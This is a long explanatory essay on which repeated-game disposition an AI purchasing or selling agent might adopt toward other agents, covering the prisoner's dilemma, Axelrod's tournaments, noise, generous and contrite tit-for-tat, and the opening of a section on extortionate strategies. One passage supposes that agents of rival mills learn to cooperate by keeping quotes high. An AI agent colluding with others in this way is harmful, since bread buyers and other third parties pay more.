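# What Repeated-Game Disposition an AI Agent Should Adopt Toward Other Agents When It Acts for a User

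## The repeated game an agent plays for its user

Companies and individuals now use AI agents to buy, sell, schedule and bargain for them. Such an agent tends to meet the same other agents repeatedly. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a series of such meetings is treated as a repeated game, in which each side can respond to what the other did earlier. A disposition is a rule for how to respond, fixed before the first meeting. An agent might treat the other side as it was treated, overlook an occasional lapse, or press for as much as the other side will concede.

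Theorists have studied rules for playing repeated games since the 1950s, mostly assuming that players keep their own winnings. But an AI agent's winnings go to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. An agent that chooses moves for a principal is a delegate, and the agent it deals with, which acts for a different principal, is its counterpart.

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI negotiators to settle binding terms with suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Amazon's software marketplace lets a company give an agent a budget and rules for which purchases a person must approve (Shao, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, 2026). An executive at the compliance firm Vanta told Shao that he expects agents to make small, high-volume purchases on their own, while people stay involved in deals of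 seven figures or more. The same two agents are also most likely to meet repeatedly when purchases are small and frequent.

### Cooperating, defecting and bargaining hard

Suppose a bakery chain's purchasing agent orders flour every week from one supplier's agent. The buyer's agent cooperates by forecasting the bakeries' needs honestly and paying on time. The supplier's agent cooperates by reporting its true stock and honouring the price it quoted. The buyer's agent defects if it pays three weeks late or inflates a forecast to reserve flour the bakeries will never take. The supplier's agent defects if it promises flour that is not in the warehouse, or quotes $900 for a pallet and bills $980 once the bakeries depend on the flour.

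Driving a hard bargain is not on that list, because it only changes how the two sides divide the gain from a trade. Suppose a pallet costs the supplier $800 to deliver and is worth $1,000 to the bakeries. Any price in between divides the same $200, so a purchasing agent that talks the price down from $900 to $830 moves $70 from the supplier to the bakeries. Breaking a quote reduces the total gain, because the buyer loses more than the supplier gains. The buyer has to pay for a rushed order elsewhere or idle a production line, and afterwards keeps spare stock because it can no longer rely on the supplier's figures.

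So a delegate can be tough on price and still cooperate in the sense that matters here. But the boundary is sometimes unclear. Haggling that ends without a deal wastes the whole $200, and bluffing about one's top price is somewhere between keeping quiet and lying about stock.

The standard way to put numbers on this is the prisoner's dilemma. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Supplier's agent cooperates | Supplier's agent defects |
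|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer's agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four values have conventional letters: T = 5 for defecting alone (the temptation), R = 3 for mutual cooperation (the reward), P = 1 for mutual defection (the punishment) and S = 0 for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff). In a single week, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the counterpart does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But if both agents defect, each principal gets 1 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

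Defecting reduces the two principals' combined payoff, while haggling only changes how they split it. The combined payoff is 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one defects, and 2 if both defect. A harder bargain over price might change the split from 3 and 3 to 3.5 and 2.5, but the total would still be 6. Because 2R > T + S, the two agents also cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every week.

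The flour example applies to other goods too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes Bill, who has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose, who has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps, so each is better off keeping their own cap whatever the other does, even though both prefer a swap to no swap. On this view, every market for exchange has to overcome the dilemma or find a way around it.

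### Writing a disposition down

Defining a disposition exactly requires two more pieces of notation. The first is the continuation probability, δ, which is the chance after each round that the same two agents play another. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so a weekly arrangement that both sides expect to last about a year has δ = 51/52, or roughly 0.98. The same symbol can also represent impatience, with next week's payoff counting for slightly less than this week's, and the algebra hardly changes.

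The other is a way of writing rules. A rule could depend on everything that has happened between the two agents, so the number of possible rules is enormous. Much of the literature therefore works with memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) writes such a strategy as four probabilities of cooperating, (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD), where the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the counterpart's. For the buyer's agent, p_CD is the chance that it cooperates this week if last week it paid on time and the supplier's agent broke a quote. The opening move needs a separate entry because no round precedes it.

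Four dispositions serve as reference points:

- **Always cooperate**, (1, 1, 1, 1), cooperates in every round, whatever the counterpart has done.
- **Always defect**, (0, 0, 0, 0), defects in every round.
- **Tit-for-tat**, (1, 0, 1, 0), opens by cooperating and then copies the counterpart's last move; it won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's two well-known computer tournaments.
- **Grim trigger**, (1, 0, 0, 0), opens by cooperating and goes on until the first defection, after which it defects for good.

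When two memory-one strategies meet, the probability of each outcome in a round depends only on the outcome of the previous round. Play is therefore a Markov chain with four states, and the long-run average payoffs can be calculated from the two strategies' eight probabilities. Many papers also assume that the game never ends and that later rounds count as much as early ones. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) calls this a standard assumption. It is reasonable for a supply relationship that lasts several years but poor for one that lasts a month.

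Four rules are enough to show that none is best against every opponent. With δ = 51/52, a purchasing agent that always defects can expect 260 points against a supplier's agent that always cooperates, but only 56 against one that plays tit-for-tat or grim trigger. If it always cooperated, it could expect 156 against any of these three.

### How long the relationship must last

That comparison assumed a year of trade. With a shorter horizon, the threat of losing future business is a weaker deterrent, and below some value of δ it no longer deters anyone.

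Start with a supplier's agent that plays grim trigger. If the buyer's agent cooperates every week, it expects R/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects now, it gets T once, and from then on both sides defect, so its total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that is 2/4, or 1/2. An even chance of another round is just enough.

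Tit-for-tat needs more. Its next move depends only on the buyer's last one, so the buyer's agent has just three courses worth comparing: cooperate throughout, defect throughout, or defect and then make amends, over and over. Defecting throughout earns exactly what it earned against grim trigger, so 1/2 is enough to deter it. The alternating course earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Cooperating throughout is at least as good when

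R/(1 − δ) ≥ (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), which rearranges to δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is the best strategy only if the discount factor δ is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once its counterpart does, so an occasional defection loses less than it would against grim trigger. At δ = 0.6, a purchasing agent facing tit-for-tat can expect a total discounted payoff of 7.5 from steady cooperation, 6.5 from steady defection and about 7.8 from paying late every other week.

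A threshold of 1/2 corresponds to an expected two rounds, and 2/3 to an expected three. The weekly flour order should last many more rounds than that, as would most standing supply arrangements.

The gap between the two thresholds depends on the payoffs. In the cap exchange, if each person values their own cap at 1 and the other's at k, with k greater than 1, the payoffs are T = 1 + k, R = k, P = 1 and S = 0. Both thresholds then equal 1/k, so tit-for-tat deters defection as well as grim trigger does. The more each side gains from the trade, the shorter the relationship that can sustain it. A principal can check whether repetition will protect a particular deal by putting that deal's figures into the formulas.

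### The folk theorem

Passing the thresholds makes lasting cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If the supplier's agent always defects, the buyer's agent can do no better than always defect too, however long the relationship lasts. Two always-defecting agents are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing its own alone. Two tit-for-tat agents are also in a Nash equilibrium once δ reaches 2/3.

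The folk theorem generalises the point. For any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each agent more than the 1 per round it could secure by itself, some equilibrium yields that pair if δ is close enough to 1. As with grim trigger, the agents follow a pattern, and any departure from it brings permanent defection, which loses the departing agent more than it could gain by departing.

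The pattern need not be fair. Suppose the buyer's agent pays late every fourth week and on time otherwise, while the supplier's agent always cooperates. The buyer averages 3.5 a week and the supplier 2.25. The supplier's agent would prefer prompt payment, but if any protest leads to permanent defection, it would get 1 a week, so it does better to accept the late payments. This arrangement is also an equilibrium, as is a pattern with mutual cooperation in half the weeks, or a tenth of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is an equilibrium for every such fraction.

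Tit-for-tat has no special standing among these equilibria, and it fails a common test that many of them pass. The test, called subgame perfection, requires a strategy to remain a best reply even after something has gone wrong. If both agents play tit-for-tat and the supplier's agent breaks a single quote, the buyer's agent must retaliate, and its weekly payoffs become 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If it ignored the broken quote instead, it would earn 3 every week, which is worth more for any δ above 2/3. In that case, tit-for-tat commits the agent to a punishment that loses its own user money.

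Equilibrium reasoning rules out very few strategies, so a principal cannot use it to choose between a delegate that retaliates, one that forgives and one that pays late every fourth week. The choice has to rest on facts the folk theorem leaves out, such as which counterparts the delegate is likely to meet and how often a payment goes astray by accident.

### Known endings and single meetings

All of this assumes that another round is always possible. If the flour contract instead runs for exactly 52 weeks and both agents know it, neither has a future to protect in week 52, so both defect. Cooperating in week 51 can't change that, so both defect then too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier week. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* states that mutual defection is the only equilibrium when there is one round or a known finite number of them.

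People do not defect in every round of a long game just because its length is fixed. In early 1950 the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, pointed out that people cannot reason backwards through a hundred moves. In general, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length until the last few rounds.

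That explanation is weaker for software, which can easily count back from week 52. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts one that applies better. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance that the other follows tit-for-tat, both can rationally cooperate until near the end. Two delegates that cannot inspect each other's rules are in that position. Still, a principal would be unwise to rely on this uncertainty, because a rolling arrangement with no fixed end date is a simple precaution that leaves backward induction no last round to start from.

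In a one-off meeting, δ = 0, and no disposition can help because there is no later round in which to reward or punish. Nor can any disposition sustain full cooperation when δ is below 1/2, because even permanent defection, the harshest penalty in the game, is too weak. Such deals depend on something outside the game to keep them honest, such as an enforceable contract, a deposit, or the principal's own wish to deal fairly. Public ratings can make a series of single meetings much like a repeated game if they let next month's counterparts see how an agent treated this month's.

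### Playing for someone else

The theory so far would apply just as well to two shopkeepers, but an agent acting for a user differs from a shopkeeper in at least three ways that affect which disposition it should adopt.

When an agent plays a repeated game for its user, the payoffs go to the user. If the agent forgives a late payment, it gives away the user's money, not its own. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) argues that, for this reason, training models to be kind to everyone is often not enough. It says that an agent with access to someone's bank account should not make gifts without permission, and that one negotiating a contract should not split the difference when a better deal is possible. The paper looks instead for cooperation based on mutual benefit.

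The argument is also a reason to avoid spite, because a delegate that keeps punishing a supplier after this has stopped benefiting the principal is spending the principal's money. The payoffs reflect whatever the principal cares about, which may include more than money. A bakery chain that cares about its reputation for fair dealing may value an unnoticed late payment at well below 5.

A delegate's rule is also set before play begins. The philosopher Peter Danielson, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, treats a strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and asks which algorithm would do well against a variety of likely opponents. A company that sets budgets and approval rules for a purchasing agent faces a similar design problem. Fixing the rule early can make threats more credible. A counterpart knows that a person who threatens never to trade again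 may relent, but a program can be built to carry out the threat. The disadvantage is that the program will also carry it out when a payment is late because of a bank's mistake.

Finally, the same rule may run for millions of users at once, so a delegate will often meet copies of itself. A delegate that always defects does badly against its copies, earning 1 per round, while one that plays tit-for-tat earns 3.

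Judging a disposition therefore means weighing more than one interest. The principal's interest comes first because the delegate works for the principal, and most of the theory measures only that interest. The interests of third parties, meaning anyone affected other than the two principals, also matter. If the agents of two rival flour mills learn to cooperate by keeping their quotes high, both mills gain and people who buy bread pay more. Such cooperation between agents that should be competing is collusion, and a payoff table with only two players leaves out the harm to third parties.

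The last interest to consider is that of the whole population of agents and the people they serve. A purchasing agent that pays late every fourth week benefits its principal as long as suppliers tolerate it. If every purchasing agent did the same, suppliers' agents might start demanding payment in advance or padding their quotes, and buyers who had always paid on time would bear part of the cost. The supplier's own losses count here too. Its agent looks after it in any one deal, but a firm that sells flour is also a buyer in the wheat market.

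## Reciprocal and forgiving strategies

Whether a delegate should retaliate, forgive or occasionally cheat depends on the counterparts it will meet. In 1979 Axelrod set out to learn what works against a mixture of opponents. He invited other people to write programs that played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, ran the programs against one another, and added up the points.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

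Game theorists from five disciplines sent in fourteen programs for the first tournament, as Axelrod recounts in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He added a fifteenth that chose its moves at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 per round. Axelrod ran the contest five times and ranked the programs by their average score per match. Two programs that always cooperate with each other score 600 each in a match, and two that always defect score 200 each.

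Tit-for-tat won with an average score of 504. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it, and it was the simplest program entered. Axelrod calls a program nice if it is never the first to defect, leaving aside the last move or two. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, with average scores between 472 and 504. The highest average among the other programs was 401.

Nice programs scored about 600 against one another, so their order depended on how they handled the rest. One of these others, DOWNING, estimated how often its opponent cooperated after each of its own moves, and chose whatever those estimates favoured. It started from the assumption that opponents would not respond to it at all, and therefore defected in the first two rounds. Tit-for-tat answered those defections and went back to cooperating as soon as DOWNING did, so DOWNING's estimates came to favour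 cooperation, and tit-for-tat averaged 597 points against it. A program that played grim trigger averaged 207 against the same opponent, according to the score table in Rapoport, Seale and Colman's *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015). (Amnon Rapoport, its first author, is not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.)

Tit-for-tat did much worse against JOSS, which played tit-for-tat itself except that it defected one time in ten after its opponent had cooperated. In a match that Axelrod prints move by move, JOSS made an unprovoked defection at move 6. Tit-for-tat defected in response at move 7, JOSS did the same at move 8, and the two kept alternating defections. JOSS made another unprovoked defection at move 25, and from then on both programs defected in every round. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236.

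Axelrod concluded that even expert entrants had been too competitive and too slow to forgive. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, would have won the tournament. He had sent it to prospective contestants as the sample program, but nobody submitted it.

Axelrod gave entrants to the second tournament a full analysis of the first. He received sixty-two programs from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists. Each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so nobody could plan a defection for the final move. Anyone could have submitted tit-for-tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again. Nice programs took fourteen of the top fifteen places and only one of the bottom fifteen.

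This time tit-for-two-tats came only 24th. Some entrants had read the same analysis and written programs to exploit forgiving opponents. One of them, TESTER, defects on the first move. If its opponent ever defects, it cooperates once and then plays tit-for-tat; otherwise it soon starts defecting every other move. TESTER never defects twice in a row, so tit-for-two-tats never retaliates. TESTER alternately scores 5 and 3, averaging 4, while tit-for-two-tats averages 1.5. But TESTER finished 46th, because other programs punished the defections that easygoing ones tolerated.

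Axelrod also simulated a long series of tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew in proportion to its score. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about two hundred generations. Then the programs it exploited died out, and by the thousandth generation it had disappeared too. Tit-for-tat had the largest share by then and was still gaining.

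He attributed its success to four traits:

- **Nice:** it never defects first, so it does not start quarrels.
- **Provocable:** it answers a defection at once, which makes defecting unprofitable.
- **Forgiving:** it goes back to cooperating as soon as its opponent does.
- **Clear:** an opponent can soon predict its moves, and can work out that cooperating is the best reply.

### Winning on points without winning a match

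Tit-for-tat never outscores its opponent in a match. It starts a run of defections only after the opponent defects against its cooperation, a move that earns the opponent 5 points and tit-for-tat 0. The run ends only after the opponent cooperates while tit-for-tat is still defecting, which earns tit-for-tat 5 points and the opponent 0. So however long the match, the scores are either level or the opponent leads by 5. For example, tit-for-tat lost to JOSS by 241 to 236.

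Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments because most of its matches were high-scoring draws or narrow defeats. It won no matches in the first tournament, so it would have come last if Axelrod had ranked programs by wins. The program with the most wins, twelve, came eleventh on points. Rapoport and colleagues found no significant correlation between ranking by wins and ranking by points in that tournament (−0.10), and a clearly negative one (−0.45) in a 2004 tournament of 223 programs.

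They count this against Axelrod because most sports rank competitors by wins, but total points are the better measure for a principal. A bakery chain gains nothing from making more out of the flour trade than the mill does. It would rather get 3 a week while the mill also gets 3 than get 1.2 while the mill gets 1.1. A developer that tested purchasing agents by how often they outscored the other side would be choosing them on a measure that is barely related to what users earn, or negatively related to it. The exception is a principal that competes with the counterpart in another market, where the counterpart's gain is partly the principal's loss.

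### How much depended on the field and the format

Rapoport and colleagues also object to the format. They used the scores from the first tournament to simulate a two-stage contest, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Tit-for-tat reached the final in 42% of the 756,756 possible draws, more often than any other program. But it won only 11% of the contests, while two other nice programs won 30% and 25%.

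Both of those programs beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, exactly the score that results from defecting in the last two of 200 rounds. This suggests that they gained a few points from knowing when the match would end. No program knew this in the second tournament, and tit-for-tat still won, so the format objection only slightly weakens the case for using it in an open-ended relationship.

Their point about the field of entrants is harder to answer. DOWNING and one other low-scoring program largely determined the order of the top eight, and a different nice program might have won if the low scorers had been different. Tit-for-tat's success also depends on the payoffs. With T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but by the formula (T − R)/(R − S), tit-for-tat deters defection only if δ is at least 49/51, or about 0.96. Human players cooperated in under 27% of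 rounds in that version, compared with 77% in the most cooperative of the seven versions that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah tested in the 1960s.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times to see how much the field mattered. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a program by Otto Borufsen that had originally come third won 31%. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it can escape alternating and mutual defection, and every 25 moves it checks whether its opponent looks random or hostile.

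The researchers then added strategies from a library of 209 later ones. With one to four of these added, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. With all 209 added, the best of the original programs was Borufsen's, in sixteenth place, and tit-for-tat ranked below it. Axelrod's field had suited tit-for-tat unusually well because its programs cooperated in 75% of their moves. They cooperated this often partly because many entrants had designed them with tit-for-tat in mind.

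Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, used computers to train strategies and entered them in a tournament of 176 strategies, which they repeated 50,000 times. They trained them mainly with evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best performers in each generation and vary them to make the next. Trained strategies took the top eleven places. The winner, which looked up each move in a table indexed by the opponent's first two moves and both sides' last two, averaged 2.955 points a round. Tit-for-tat did not win a single repetition. The library of strategies they drew on has since grown to about 240, and Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, had language models play against them.

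Training produced strategies that followed much of Axelrod's advice. The leading strategies never defected first, cooperated fully with other strong strategies, and retaliated quickly. But they were also more complicated than tit-for-tat and took more from weak opponents. One trained memory-one strategy, which came tenth, has cooperation probabilities of about (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). It forgives a lone defection roughly half the time, but if it defects while its opponent cooperates, it keeps defecting for as long as the opponent cooperates.

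The largest study, *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024), covers 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. Some tournaments had errors, some had matches that could end after any round, and some had both. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament. Winners tended to cooperate about as often as the average entrant in their tournament. This may explain tit-for-tat's early success, since copying an opponent keeps a program's cooperation close to the average without having to calculate it.

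Glynatsi and colleagues keep two of Axelrod's recommendations, with conditions. They advise being nice when there are no errors or matches are long, and retaliating readily in short matches but more generously when there are errors. They drop his warnings against cleverness and against envy, by which he meant trying to earn more than the opponent. But in their data, strategies that were more likely to cooperate after being exploited tended to rank worse in all four kinds of tournament, even after a regression adjusted for other features. On a scale where the winner ranks 0 and the last program 1, always forgiving, compared with never forgiving, was associated with a rank 0.30 worse in standard tournaments and 0.41 worse when matches could end at any time. With errors and a fixed match length, the rank was only 0.06 worse.

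### What one mistake does

Game theorists call such errors noise. A payment can go astray even though the buyer's agent sent it correctly, or it can arrive on time but be missing from the supplier's records. Suppose both agents play tit-for-tat and a bank fault delays the payment in week 2.

| Week | Buyer's agent | Supplier's agent | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
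| 2 | defects by mistake | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

The two agents take turns defecting, as happened after the single broken quote earlier. Neither rule can end the alternation, and each principal now averages 2.5 a week instead of 3.

Only another mistake changes the pattern, and it may make things worse. If the agent that was about to defect cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation. If the agent that was about to cooperate defects by accident, both defect from then on. The two accidents are equally likely. A further mistake, whether during mutual cooperation or mutual defection, starts the alternation again. In the long run the agents therefore spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes, and each principal averages

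(3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

The long-run shares do not depend on the error rate, but rarer errors make each phase last longer. If each move has a 1% chance of going wrong, one of the two players makes a mistake about once in fifty rounds, so two firms that trade weekly could spend a year in whichever phase the last mistake put them in.

Errors also changed the results of Axelrod's second tournament when Knight and colleagues reran it with a 1% chance of flipping each move. The overall cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%. Tit-for-tat dropped from first place to below Borufsen's program, which came tenth. The researchers note that the comparison is a little unfair because Axelrod's entrants had no reason to prepare for errors.

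### Generous tit-for-tat and its limit

The simplest repair is to forgive some defections. Like tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat cooperates after the other agent cooperates, but after a defection it still cooperates with probability *q*. As a memory-one strategy it is (1, q, 1, q). If *q* is too small, the agents keep retaliating for a long time, and if it is too large, the other agent can gain by defecting.

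To find the limit, suppose the relationship is long enough that we can ignore its end. The supplier's agent plays generous tit-for-tat, and the buyer's agent considers exploiting it. Since the supplier's agent looks only at the last move, the buyer's agent has two kinds of exploitation to compare with steady cooperation.

It could defect once and then cooperate again. The defection gains T − R straight away. In the next round the supplier's agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the buyer R − S. The defection does not pay as long as

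T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), which rearranges to q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

Or it could defect in every round. It would then get T whenever the supplier's agent forgives and P whenever it does not. This is no better than cooperating as long as

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, which rearranges to q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

Both conditions must hold, so the highest safe rate of forgiveness is

min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

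At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, and the limit is 1/3. An agent that forgave half of all defections would lose money to a buyer that paid late every other week, because the buyer would average 3.25 instead of the 3 it would get by always paying on time.

A shorter relationship leaves less room for forgiveness. With continuation probability δ, the first term becomes 1 − (T − R)/(δ(R − S)). This term equals 0.32 for the weekly flour order, where δ = 51/52, and falls to zero at δ = 2/3, where even tit-for-tat only just deters defection.

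A forgiveness rate of 1/3 repairs most of the damage from noise. When two agents use it, a mistake sets off two further defections on average before one of them forgives. With a 1% chance of error on each move, each principal averages about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 when both agents play tit-for-tat. However, generous tit-for-tat does worse than tit-for-tat against a counterpart that always defects. It averages 2/3 of a point a round instead of 1, and the defector's average rises from 1 to 2.33.

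In the tournaments, generous tit-for-tat did best where most entrants were cooperative. When Knight and colleagues combined Axelrod's entrants with those of a later tournament that included zero-determinant strategies, the version that forgives a third of defections came third, just ahead of tit-for-tat. But the limit on *q* matters more to a delegate than to a tournament entrant. Harper and colleagues did not let programs keep information between matches, so no program could learn which opponents forgave freely and use that in later matches. A firm whose agent deals with the same supplier every week, or with many suppliers that run the same software, can learn how freely they forgive.

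### Win-stay lose-shift and contrition

An agent playing win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1), repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if it earned 1 or 0. Suppose two agents play this way and the buyer's agent defects by mistake. The next week, the buyer's agent defects again because it earned 5, and the supplier's agent switches to defecting because it earned 0. Both then earn 1, so both return to cooperating two weeks after the mistake.

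Win-stay lose-shift is much weaker against constant defection. It cooperates and gets 0, switches to defecting and gets 1, then switches back. The defector alternates between 5 and 1, averaging 3, which is what it would have earned by cooperating. The rule deters constant defection only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which at these payoffs is 2/2, or 1. So if there is any chance that the relationship will end, a counterpart does slightly better by always defecting. Larger gains from trade lower the threshold. In the cap exchange, where each person values the other's cap at k times their own, the threshold is 1/(k − 1), so k = 3 brings it down to 1/2.

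Under contrite tit-for-tat, the agent that made the mistake is responsible for restoring cooperation. It plays tit-for-tat, except that after defecting by accident it accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. For example, if a buyer's agent accidentally pays late, the supplier's agent retaliates once, the buyer's agent does not retaliate in turn, and both go back to cooperating.

The rules differ in how long a dispute lasts and who loses from it. The table shows what each principal gains or loses, compared with uninterrupted cooperation, when both agents follow the same rule and the only error is one mistaken defection by the buyer's agent.

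| Rule both agents follow | Buyer (made the mistake) | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −0.5 a round, on average, without end | −0.5 a round, on average, without end |
| Tit-for-two-tats | +2 | −3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, q = 1/3 | 0 on average | −3 on average |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0 | −5 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | −1 | −1 |

Only contrite tit-for-tat both ends the dispute and leaves the side that made the mistake worse off. But it works only if both agents agree about what happened. If the payment arrived on time and the supplier's agent misread its records, the buyer's agent has no reason to be contrite. It sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates, and the two agents then take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat agents would.

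All the figures in the table come from rules playing against copies of themselves. These rules did less well in a mixed field, where they also faced opponents that never reciprocate. Harper and colleagues repeated their tournament with a 5% chance of flipping each move. None of the five versions of generous tit-for-tat reached the top fifteen, nor did win-stay lose-shift or contrite tit-for-tat. A harsh variant that plays tit-for-tat until its opponent defects twice in a row, and then always defects, came ninth. The winner, DBS, was designed to distinguish accidental defections from intended ones. Many programs in the field defected constantly, at random or in fixed cycles, and forgiving those gains nothing.

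Forgiveness did better when people played each other. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had volunteers play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the computer sometimes changed a player's chosen move. When the payoffs made cooperation an equilibrium, players cooperated substantially more, and cooperative strategies earned more than uncooperative ones. The successful strategies were lenient, meaning they did not retaliate for a first defection, and many were also forgiving, meaning they returned to cooperation after punishing. A separate team successfully replicated the experiment in 2016, according to the *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

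Laboratory volunteers probably resemble the firms a supplier deals with more than Harper's field does, since few firms choose their payment dates at random. But the volunteers still used a wide variety of strategies, which the researchers took as a sign that they had not fully learned what others were doing. Lenient strategies might earn less once exploiters had time to find them, as happened to tit-for-two-tats between Axelrod's two tournaments.

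### A late payment that may be a software fault

Suppose the delegate now acts for the flour mill. The bakery chain's payment arrives three weeks late, and the bakery's agent blames a fault in its accounting software. The mill's agent could retaliate at once, but if the explanation is true, doing so risks a long dispute with a good customer. The mill's agent has at least three milder responses.

**Forgiving at random** means playing generous tit-for-tat with *q* somewhat below 1/3. The mill's agent does not need to know why a payment was late, and the bakery cannot profit on average from paying late if every order is the same size. It can profit if orders vary, because the gain from paying late grows with the order while the penalty falls on next week's ordinary one. The bakery gains 2 by paying late on an order of the usual size and loses only 3 even if retaliation is certain, so paying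 late is worthwhile on any order more than one and a half times that size. The mill's agent can prevent this by matching the penalty to the amount that was late. Random forgiveness is also hard to explain to two customers who were treated differently for the same fault, and it gives up some of the clarity that Axelrod valued. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that language models that read strategies' code predicted randomising strategies less accurately than deterministic ones.

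**Waiting for a second offence** is easier to predict and prevents a single fault from starting a dispute. But if the mill's agent looks only at consecutive weeks, the bakery can copy TESTER and pay late every other week, which gives the mill an average of 1.5. A running count of late payments over a longer period closes this gap, much as the periodic check in Borufsen's program does. If 1% of payments go astray independently, three or more late payments in 25 weeks would happen by accident only about once in 500 such periods. The bakery could still pay late as often as the count allows, so the mill should keep the allowance small and might prefer not to announce it. Independence is also doubtful for software, because a fault tends to recur every week until someone fixes it, so an honest customer may well be late twice in a row.

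**Asking for an explanation** gives the mill's agent evidence that no strategy in the tournaments could use. A real fault usually leaves a record, such as a rejected transfer or a bank's notice, and if the fault is recurring, the bakery's agent can sometimes say when it will be repaired. The bakery's agent could also send a plausible excuse every time, since an excuse is easy to write. The mill's agent should therefore give weight to documents it can check, or to compensation.

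Compensation works like contrition, but the two sides don't lose a week of trade. In the model, paying late gains the bakery 2 and costs the mill 3. If the bakery's agent pays the mill a late fee of 3, the mill is no worse off than if the payment had come on time. The bakery ends up with 2 instead of the 3 it would have earned by paying on time, so it has no reason to be late on purpose. A bakery whose software failed can pay the fee with little harm to a valuable relationship, and if its agent refuses, the mill's agent can still retaliate. The mill's agent could abuse the arrangement by reporting punctual payments as late to collect the fee. Both agents therefore need to accept the same record of when payments arrived, and the bank's timestamp is better than either side's own books.

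## Extortionate strategies

A delegate that forgives a late payment gives up a little to keep a relationship going. It could instead use the relationship to take more than an even share, like the purchasing agent that pays late every fourth week. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a memory-one strategy can also produce an uneven split. By choosing the strategy's four probabilities, a player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate ones make the player's own gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the other player's gain.

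William Press found the first of these strategies by accident, as he recounts in *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a set of comments and replies on the website Edge. His program to search for stable strategies kept crashing because he had assumed that a player's strategy always affects that player's own score, which is not true against certain opponents.

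### Forcing a relation between two payoffs

Suppose the bakery chain's purchasing agent cooperates with probabilities (p_CC, p_CD, p_DC, p_DD) and the mill's agent with probabilities (q_CC, q_CD, q_DC, q_DD), where the subscripts list each agent's own last move first. Weekly outcomes list the buyer's move first, so CD means that only the buyer's agent cooperated. The week after a CD outcome, the buyer's agent cooperates with probability p_CD and the mill's agent with probability q_DC.

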